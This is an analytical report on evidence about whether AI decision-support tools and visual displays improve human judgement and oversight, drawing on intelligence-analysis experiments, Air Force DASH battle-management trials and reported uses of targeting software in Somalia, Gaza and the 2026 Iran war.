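| Paper | 50 | 23, 24, 65, 87 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Desktop search | 50 | 29, 42, 62, 67 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Highlighted names | 44 | 15, 29, 52, 81 | 31, 45, 49, 50 |
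| Full Jigsaw | 80 | 58, 75, 90, 95 | 50, 46, 23, 31 |

Kang and colleagues did not claim statistical significance with so few people, but the result is suggestive. The Jigsaw users came first, second, fifth and ninth of the 16. If the tool made no difference, they would do that well in only about one in 50 experiments. When they are compared with the paper group alone, the chance is one in ten. The Jigsaw users also had a training video and an extra half-hour of practice, which may have given them an advantage.

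The two best Jigsaw users opened only 31 and 23 reports, but these included all 23 that mattered. A student whose only aid was highlighted names also opened 31 and came last. The connections Jigsaw showed therefore seem to have led people to the right reports, which is what an analyst with too much to read needs. In the Ariane study, by contrast, half the analysts relied on none of the best documents.

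However, the puzzle suited Jigsaw because the plotters' names came up repeatedly and nearly half the reports were relevant. A single report of bread deliveries that shared no names with anything else would be much harder to find this way.

The scoring also rewarded people for narrowing their search. There was only one plot to find, so a student who listed people involved in other suspicious activity would have lost points. The top scorer described using Jigsaw's network diagram for "more confirmation rather than fact finding". That is a legitimate use, but Woods and colleagues asked for tools that bring up the unexpected.

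The answer sheet, a set of tables for people, places and events, may also have helped. The students who did well, whatever their method, had spent considerable time organising what they found, and several said that filling in the sheet helped them make sense of the story. Better analysts may just be more organised, but a form like this is much cheaper than software, and an agency could test one first.

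Because everyone who used paper or desktop search read every report, the experiment did not test overload. It also predates language models. A current model could read all 50 reports in seconds and would probably find the plot, so researchers now need to compare displays with a model's answer instead of with paper.

### Contests and real projects

Kang and colleagues adapted their answer sheets from a contest at VAST, an annual symposium on visual analytics. Such contests give developers data sets to try their systems on, often with a hidden story to uncover. They are a good source of test material because the organisers know the answers. But a winning entry is not strong evidence that a display improves judgement, because entrants choose their own tools, which they often built themselves, and no equally skilled team has to solve the same problem without the display. Organisers could fix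 this by assigning tools to some of the teams at random.

People in contests and experiments also start with a question and a set of documents, whereas analysts often have to define the question and find the documents themselves. *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study* (Kang and Stasko, 2014) gives a fuller account of the ten-week student projects at Mercyhurst College. The 14 students worked on real questions from clients, such as how to recognise an employee who might become a threat to a defence department. Agreeing on the exact question took until the third week.

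The teams then drew a map of the issues they needed to research. Their instructor said that analysts usually keep such a map in their heads, and that it influences their judgements far more than the data do. If an analyst's map of the barracks problem has branches for vehicles, fuel and radio traffic but none for food, nobody will collect the bakery report, and a display of the collected reports won't show it. Displaying the map itself might help more, because a colleague could notice that food is missing.

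The students kept collecting information until the ninth week, so a test on a fixed set of documents leaves out much of the job. But the field study did not compare tools, so it does not show whether a display would have improved the teams' conclusions. Kang and Stasko also note that the students worked without the bureaucracy and security restrictions of a real agency.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

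The US Navy has tested displays on experienced officers who had only minutes to decide. It did this research after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives a different account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of its findings that Aegis had collected accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to.

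In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. An operator detected a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do. In the last half-minute or so, the crew told him that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing.

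The displays may have contributed to that mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, the main Aegis screen did not show altitude and speed, and an officer had to call them up on a smaller one. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, that the crew confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with a different aircraft's.

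Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive. The aircraft was heading straight for a ship in the middle of a battle and had not answered its warnings, so the captain might have fired anyway. That seems plausible, so a better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe still suggested looking at ways for the ship's large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said that the cruisers' displays would change.

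### The Navy's display trial

The Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that the programme was also a response to the attack on the USS Stark, in which sailors died after the captain judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire. A display that only made crews quicker to shoot might have protected the Stark, but it would have made another mistaken attack like the Vincennes's more likely.

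Officers use about a dozen pieces of information to judge whether an aircraft is a threat, such as its altitude, speed, radar signals and response to warnings. Two or three of these are rarely enough. An aircraft below 10,000 feet is more likely to be a threat and one above 20,000 feet usually is not, but many fly in between. Flight 655 was at just over 13,000 feet when the Vincennes fired. An officer watching five aircraft might have to remember 60 items, many of them changing.

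Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced officers using their existing displays confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also stuck to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

The researchers decided that their new display should arrange the ship's existing data around the decisions officers had to make, without filtering or heavy processing. When an officer selected an aircraft, one panel plotted its altitude and distance over time, together with the reach of each side's weapons. Another showed which responses the crew had planned and when to carry them out. A third listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, and the assumptions behind each view. For example, an officer who saw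 that the case for a threat depended on the aircraft being armed could send a friendly aircraft to look. However, the display ranked aircraft by priority, so it still influenced what officers noticed.

Eight expert teams tried a prototype in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with a great many aircraft and ships and little time to work out what their crews intended.

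With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, although by the end there was no real difference. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They spent less time asking one another for sensor data, presumably because they could see it. The prototype did not change how often they took the more provocative steps of warning aircraft or targeting them with radar.

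This is probably the best evidence that a display can improve judgement, because the users were experts, each team worked both with and without the prototype, and the researchers varied the order of the scenarios. Recognising a threat earlier gives a commander more choices, so the gain matters even though teams working without the prototype eventually caught up.

But the paper's measures do not include how often crews fired on harmless aircraft, the mistake that prompted the research. Officers thought the panel of evidence for and against would help prevent this mistake, but they spent more time on the panels that showed an aircraft's movements and the planned responses. The researchers could not tell which panels had produced the gains, so the evidence panel may have contributed little.

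The trial also involved a different kind of overload from an intelligence analyst's. The officers had too little time to keep track of many contacts, but all the contacts could appear on a few screens, unlike 42,000 documents. A later paper on the same trial, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998), says that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

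### Soldiers with an AI search tool

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that combined a language model with visual aids. In the study, 29 German soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful, but all of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search could not easily pick out the useful ones.

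Fourteen of the soldiers could ask questions in plain language, read automatic summaries, and see names and places in colour or on a map. The other 15 could search by keyword and see the opening words of each paragraph. The researchers compared both groups with seven experienced analysts, who took nearly four hours on average.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 on the main questions, while those without it scored 11.5. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. The gain came mostly from questions with short factual answers, and there was no clear difference on questions that required a longer argument. The AI search also gave wrong answers to two trick questions. For instance, when the soldiers asked which other nations had taken part in a US air strike, the correct answer was "none", but the software found a passage that seemed to name some. Newer models may handle such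 questions better.

These results are better evidence about search and summaries than about displays. Several soldiers liked the idea of the map and the colours but overlooked them among the other features. Three had planned to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up because the software made mistakes, such as labelling people as places. The soldiers rated the summaries 4.2 and the labelling 3.1 on a five-point scale. Because the experiment tested all the features together, it cannot show what the map would have added if the soldiers had noticed it.

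The soldiers with AI did better than the others but were no more confident. That is reassuring, because extra confidence can lead people to check less. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper reports no conflict of interest.

### A trial with professionals and too much data

None of these trials gave professional analysts a collection of documents too large to read. The Ariane study did, but it had no display to compare with the usual tools. An agency could make that comparison by giving 40 analysts 100,000 public reports about one region, with some invented reports added. Each analyst would spend two days on each of two problems, one with ranked search and a current language model, and the other with the same tools plus a visual display. Half would start with the display, and everyone would get enough practice with both sets of tools beforehand.

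The invented reports would contain the answer to the question the analysts were asked, and several surprises outside its scope. Analysts should be able to spot some of these surprises only by connecting two reports, such as those on the bakery's deliveries and the empty barracks. A report that arrives on the second afternoon should disprove something that seemed certain on the first day.

The researchers would count the surprises each analyst found, the false conclusions in the final briefing, and the analysts who noticed that the early report was out of date. Assessors who did not know which tools an analyst had used would score the work on Zelik and colleagues' eight attributes. The researchers should also run the language model alone on both problems, because the display would add little if the model found everything.

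The number of surprises matters because few analysts are available. If each analyst had one surprise to find, and the display raised the share who found it from 30% to 50%, a reliable test would need more than 90 analysts in each group. Planting five surprises in each problem, and testing each analyst both with and without the display, should reduce the number of analysts needed to a few dozen.

At least two of the five should be in reports that the search ranks near the bottom. If analysts with the display found those no more often than analysts without it, agencies would have little reason to prefer visual analytics to a better ranking.

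## What military exercises measure

The US armed forces already test AI tools with serving personnel in large exercises, and these exercises could supply much of the missing evidence about oversight. So far, officials have mostly published figures on how quickly the tools work and how many options they produce.

The most detailed figures come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Several companies and a team of military programmers each build a tool for part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces in combat. Battle managers then use the tools in a simulated war.

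### The first two DASH experiments

In DASH 1, an Air Force exercise in April 2025, battle managers decided what a force could do about something it had found, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with new software. According to an Air Force press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), decisions took a seventh of the time on average with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, because the battle managers used the software second.

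DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for each target. The Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

Days later, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the experiments, was more guarded, saying in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

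Both accounts can be true. If people often propose plans that would fail, software with the same error rate will produce far more failing plans because it generates more options. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate for DASH 2, but it reported that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. With 300 options for a target, the fix would reduce the number of invalid ones from about 90 to fewer than 30.

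The figures for speed and volume are hard to reconcile. Claude said the software took about 8 seconds and people took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, put the figure at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude also said the software produced 10 options and people produced three, but 6,000 options for 20 problems works out to 300 per problem. The two men may have been describing different tools or different stages of the work.

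Some of the software's best suggestions may be the hardest to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The software can help him by suggesting the satellite, but he may not notice if the satellite can't see the target.

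### DASH 3 and its caveats

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action, which might combine a bomber with refuelling aircraft, jamming and a cyberattack. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, along with six companies and a military software team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

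Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted, and pressed people to answer at once. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data that battle managers normally use. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered some of them under stress, whereas Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

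These conditions probably lowered the people's score, so a trained crew using its own systems might do much better than 48%. The comparison still has some value because real wars also produce unfamiliar problems, and the software was new to these conditions too.

The best-scoring company had also prepared its data thoroughly, standardising the spreadsheets and converting the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% therefore measures both the software and its developers' preparation. That preparation was reasonable, but a headquarters under attack may not have anyone free to do it.

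The top score among several tools also tends to overstate the winning tool's accuracy. Suppose seven tools each produced 30 plans, and each had a long-run accuracy of 90%. About three times in four, at least one tool would get 29 (97%) or more of its plans right by luck. The Air Force has not published how many plans it scored, so the size of this effect is unknown. AI has improved a great deal since September 2025, and a current tool might well reach 97% without luck.

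The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. These announcements may not have tested for the mistake Claude described after DASH 2, in which the software overlooked clouds above a target.

According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

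### What a fast answer leaves to the reviewer

The Air Force's DASH experiments measured how fast software produces options and, in some cases, what share of those options were workable. Oversight also depends on how well people choose among the options and how often they reject a bad one. The Air Force's public accounts give no figures for either.

At one minute each, checking 6,000 options would take 100 hours. In practice, people would check only those the software ranked highest:

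| Options checked per problem | Time needed for 20 problems | Options nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 hour | 5,940 |
| 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5,800 |
| 300 | 100 hours | 0 |

One person working for the full hour could check three options per problem, the same number that Claude said people produced themselves. Checking so few may be sensible, because nobody needs 300 ways to hit one target. But the ranking then determines which options a person checks, so an exercise should measure how often the best option is in the top three.

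Checking also uses up some of the time saved. On Claude's figures, the software would produce ten options in 8 seconds and a person would need ten minutes to check them. The whole job would take about 10 minutes, compared with 16 for people working alone. Checking only the top three would bring the total down to a little over 3 minutes, about five times as fast as people alone.

The effect on mistakes depends on how a force uses the extra speed. Suppose a crew produces one plan every 19 minutes and 52% of its plans would fail, which is about 1.6 bad plans an hour. Software that produced one plan a minute, with 3% of them bad, would produce about 1.8 an hour, but these would be scattered among 58 good ones, and people tend to miss rare errors. If the crew instead asked the software for only three plans an hour, it would receive a bad one about every 11 hours.

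A valid plan can still be a poor choice. One plan might use up the last long-range missiles to destroy a single launcher, while another might destroy it with a cheaper weapon after a short delay. Scoring each plan only as viable or not would miss this difference.

Henley's account of DASH 3 treats the participants' growing trust in the software as a sign of success. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust because they were a good starting point. Her trust seems reasonable if she then fixed the remaining 20%. The Air Force had seven tools of varying quality, so it could have tested whether people trusted the better ones more, which would have been far more informative than a general rise in trust.

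### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, an event called MASH combined the three functions from the earlier experiments. One company's tool suggested what to do about a target, a second company's ranked the weapons, and a third's built the full plan. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. That is about ten minutes per task, but it is unclear how much of that time the team spent checking the software's output.

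Joining tools makes checking harder. If the first tool wrongly rules out jamming a radar and recommends bombing it, the second may choose an excellent bomb and the third may plan an excellent route. A battle manager who examined only the finished plan might find nothing wrong with it. MASH gave all the tools a common display, so the work looked the same whichever company's software was running. This is convenient, but it could hide that one step came from a weaker tool.

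Airmen and Space Force personnel at MASH served as expert evaluators, looking for flaws in the software's reasoning and reporting them to the developers sitting behind them, who made changes quickly. This is a good way to improve software, and officials reported more and better plans in the second week. But the process does not measure how many flaws the evaluators missed, and people assigned to find faults will probably find more of them than people trying to win a battle. The analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, and Ohlund described only early trends in speed and the number of viable options.

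The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* explains that software tracked how each trial ran, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to the crews and developers. The rules of engagement, which set out when a force may attack, changed during the scenario. That would be a good test of oversight, because a plan the rules allowed at 10:00 might break them at 10:15. Henley does not report whether anyone approved a plan that the changed rules prohibited.

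Ohlund wants future experiments to include ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". These would be closer to real command but harder to score, and the share of viable plans would matter less than the reasons for choosing a plan.

The choice of measures matters beyond the United States. Canadian and British personnel took part in DASH 3, and four allied nations observed MASH.

### Scarlet Dragon

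The Army's best-known result comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. In the first live test, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a commercial satellite image, and a Marine missile system struck it. Passing the target digitally from the algorithm to the missile system took 743 minutes. By August 2024, it took less than a minute, according to a general's conference remarks reported in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

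The improvement is impressive, but it does not show whether the target was the right one. The first strike in the series was aimed at an inflatable tank. Armies use these as decoys, so in a real war the strike would have been a mistake.

Probasco writes in the 2024 study of how the corps built the system that about 20 people matched the "performance" of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. The larger cell handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history. Probasco does not define "performance" or give a source for the comparison. The word could mean targets per hour, the time taken for each target or something else. Army Times restated the claim as the "same workload", which is more specific.

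Even if both cells processed the same number of targets, the comparison would be uneven. The cell in Iraq worked during a real invasion, against an enemy trying to hide, while Scarlet Dragon ranged from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. The 20 people also relied on software and AI from at least 21 companies, some of whose engineers worked alongside the troops during exercises. The system may still save a great deal of labour, but the true ratio is probably well below 100 to one.

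Probasco reports some evidence of oversight. Soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is encouraging because it means people can recognise a tool that has become generally unreliable. However, Probasco gives no figures for how often soldiers spotted an occasional mistake by a tool that usually worked.

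Scarlet Dragon's purpose partly explains the lack of such measurements. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, who took part in December 2025, said in the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* that it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". Participants try out ideas and keep those that work. That freedom is valuable early on, but a force about to depend on a tool also needs a test with fixed conditions.

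### A better exercise

The Air Force could run such a test within the DASH series. Twelve crews would each spend about a working week on problems like those in DASH 3. Each crew would solve 20 problems without the software, 200 with it at ten an hour, and another 200 with it at 20 an hour, which is roughly the rate in DASH 2. The order of these three sets would vary at random between crews, so that practice did not favour the software. Developers would not change their tools once the test began.

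In 5% of the problems done with software, the organisers would secretly replace the top-ranked plan with a bad one. Some errors would be visible in the plan itself, such as a route longer than the aircraft's range. Others would be visible only in the underlying data, such as cloud over the target or a hospital that had moved into the building next door. In another 5%, the organisers would move the best plan down to 50th place to see whether anyone looked past the first few options.

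Each pace would then include 120 planted errors. That should be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50% in the share that crews reject, unless some crews are much more careful than others. The organisers would also count the good plans that crews rejected and the targets that escaped while crews were checking.

Judges from outside the programme, including experienced planners and a military lawyer, would score the crews' decisions. All the plans would be in the same format so the judges could not tell which came from software. They would ask whether each plan would work, whether it was lawful and whether a clearly better one was available. If 720 plans, including all those with planted errors, were each reviewed by two judges for 15 minutes apiece, a panel of nine could finish in a week.

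The organisers should also run the software's top-ranked plans through the simulation without human review. If the crews' choices did no better than those plans, the review would slow decisions without making them safer, and the Air Force would need to change how crews review plans or give them more time. DASH already uses unclassified data, so the Air Force could publish the share of bad plans that crews rejected without revealing how its real weapons perform.

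## What happened when the tools were used in war

When software saves time, a force can use that time to check targets or to strike more of them. Exercises don't show which it would choose in a war. Recent wars offer some evidence, but most of it comes from journalists, monitoring groups and anonymous officials, because armed forces have published very little about how they review targets.

### Uruzgan, before Maven

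On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 civilians. The crew of a Predator drone, working from an air base in Nevada, had watched the vehicles for more than three hours and reported signs that the passengers were fighters. A US Army investigation found that the crew's reporting was inaccurate and unprofessional, and that they had ignored or played down evidence that the group was harmless.

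Air Force and Army officials later told The New York Times that information overload was partly to blame. While watching the video, the team had also kept up dozens of text and radio exchanges with analysts and troops. The team did not give enough attention to the messages that reported children in the group.

Both explanations could be true, since overloaded people may hold on to whatever fits their expectations. Officials may like the second because it puts less blame on individuals. In either case, no filter had removed the reports of children, and the crew had hours to consider them. More time would not necessarily have prevented the attack, but a display that kept those reports beside the video might have helped.

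### Maven in Somalia

Project Maven's detection software reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Engineers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below give the study's main figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

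| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in average deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be chance. With so few strikes, a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

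The counts are disputed. Airwars draws on local reports and includes strikes the United States has not confirmed. Much of its information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. The US military's Africa Command counted far fewer victims, maintaining as late as February 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020).

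Even perfect counts would not show that Maven caused the increase. In 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number in the year before. The software did not arrive until near the end of Trump's first year.

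A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Shabibi could not do this because the number of strikes that used the software is classified. The study fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the data don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir, which joined the project only after the software had reached Somalia, told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

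### A correct detection in Barisha

Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven is known to have played a part. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

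Barakat, one of the men in the vehicle, told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, which would count as a success in a test of the detector. The fatal error was in judging who was inside. Better detection gives commanders more of these judgements to make, often with little time, so it can lead to more civilian deaths even when every detection is correct.

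### Target generation in Gaza

Two Israeli systems used in Gaza have attracted most of the attention. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classes both as decision support.

The clearest change was a larger supply of targets. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one system could generate about 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year before it was introduced. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) cites the magazine +972 as reporting that in earlier campaigns, at a pace of 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force ran out of targets with military value. It did not run out in October 2023. After 23 days, Israel announced that it had struck 11,000 targets,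 an average of 478 a day.

This is fairly strong evidence that the time saved was used for more strikes. A shortage of targets had limited earlier campaigns, and the software removed that limit. However, Israel's government wanted a much larger campaign after the attacks of 7 October, so the air force would probably have struck more targets than before even without AI.

There is much more dispute about how carefully people checked the targets. In April 2024, +972 cited interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers in reporting that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and handling dozens a day. The magazine also reported that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correctly linked to Hamas, and then allowed officers to adopt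 the lists without examining the underlying data. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. No outside body has had access to the records that would show who is right.

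If the officer's figures are accurate, the volume of work does not explain the short checks. Someone who spent 20 seconds on each of 60 targets would finish in 20 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the same person could have spent eight minutes on each. The officers may have had other duties, but it seems more likely that the army had decided, based on the sample, that a longer check was not worthwhile. The Israeli experiment in which soldiers were warier of a machine's recommendations than of an officer's would not detect the effect of such a decision, because its participants were free to use their own judgement. As with the Patriot crews, an organisation's instructions may matter more than how much people trust the machine.

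### One target every 86 seconds

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, US and Israeli forces had struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Airwars compared the opening days with earlier campaigns:

| Campaign | Average targets per day |
|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | About 17 |
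| United States in Yemen, 2025 | About 20 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 75 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days | 478 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, first four days of the 2026 war | About 1,000 |

The last figure is an estimate, because Israel gave a daily total only for the first day and Airwars assumed that the pace continued. Armed forces also differ in what they count as a target.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that someone had 86 seconds to review each of them, but the rate of strikes does not reveal the review time. If N teams share the work evenly and each works through the whole period, the average time available for each target is N times the interval between strikes. Teams can also start weeks earlier. The following arrangements would all produce 1,000 strikes in a day:

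| Arrangement | Average time available per target |
|---|---|
| One team reviews every target on the day | 86 seconds |
| 50 teams work around the clock on the day | 72 minutes |
| 20 teams work eight hours a day for the 30 days before | 4.8 hours |

The true figure could also be well below 86 seconds. For example, a commander could have spent ten minutes approving a list of 1,000 targets a week before the war.

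There is good evidence that much of the work took place in advance. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If that meant 6,000 hours, it comes to 90 minutes for each of the roughly 4,000 targets they struck in the first four days, although finding a target is different from checking it. The strikes also slowed after the first day, as one would expect if US forces began with a prepared list. They hit about 1,000 targets that day and about 1,000 more over the next three. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon slowed too, from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 per day later that week.

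The later pace is better evidence about review during the war. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. Checking each of 500 targets for half an hour would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. Two US intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts posted to each major command, according to The New York Times (2026). Central Command, which ran the war, therefore probably had enough people for such checks, if it chose to use them that way.

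It is unclear whether the volume of data and targets overwhelmed human review. A person familiar with US targeting told the Washington Post that it could have overwhelmed the staff. Three others said that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. These are anonymous opinions about what may have happened, and the Post also reported that the military was adding analysts to vet targets. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said publicly that people make the final decisions, but that does not establish how long they took. Normally, legal advisers review each target and a three-star commander approves it. If one commander had personally approved 1,000 targets over the month before the war, he could have spent about 14 minutes on each, but he could not have spent that long on each if he had approved them all in a single day.

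Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that after an attack the software can go through damage reports and list new targets within minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible and that the time for reviewing them is "exceedingly small". By July, US forces had reportedly struck so many targets that Cooper told Washington the list was mostly exhausted. In this war too, more of the time saved seems to have gone into strikes than into checking targets, but nobody outside the military can say whether each check became shorter.

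### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's naval base next door. Satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls were also visible.

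The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but in March officials told The New York Times that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. They said the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied old data that labelled the school a military target, and officers at Central Command used the data to create the coordinates.

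Later press reports, also based on anonymous officials, described more failures. A reviewer looking at the target could have caught some of them but not others:

| Reported failure | Could a reviewer have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The target data still labelled the building as military | Yes, by comparing recent images with old ones |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system with no link to the main database | No, unless the reviewer knew to search the other system |
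| Commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date | Yes, because the warnings were in the targeting software |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information | Only by knowing that nobody else had checked |

The analyst's note was correct, but the people approving the target could not see it, much as if a filter had discarded it, although nobody chose to do so. The handling of the warnings is harder to excuse. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes sources who said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings included repeated calls to verify the intelligence again.

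Where the fault lies depends on how many targets carried such a warning. If only 20 out of 1,000 did, one analyst could have checked them in about a day, and bypassing the warnings was reckless. If 800 did, commanders faced something closer to alert fatigue, and the main failure was starting a war with a target list that was mostly out of date.

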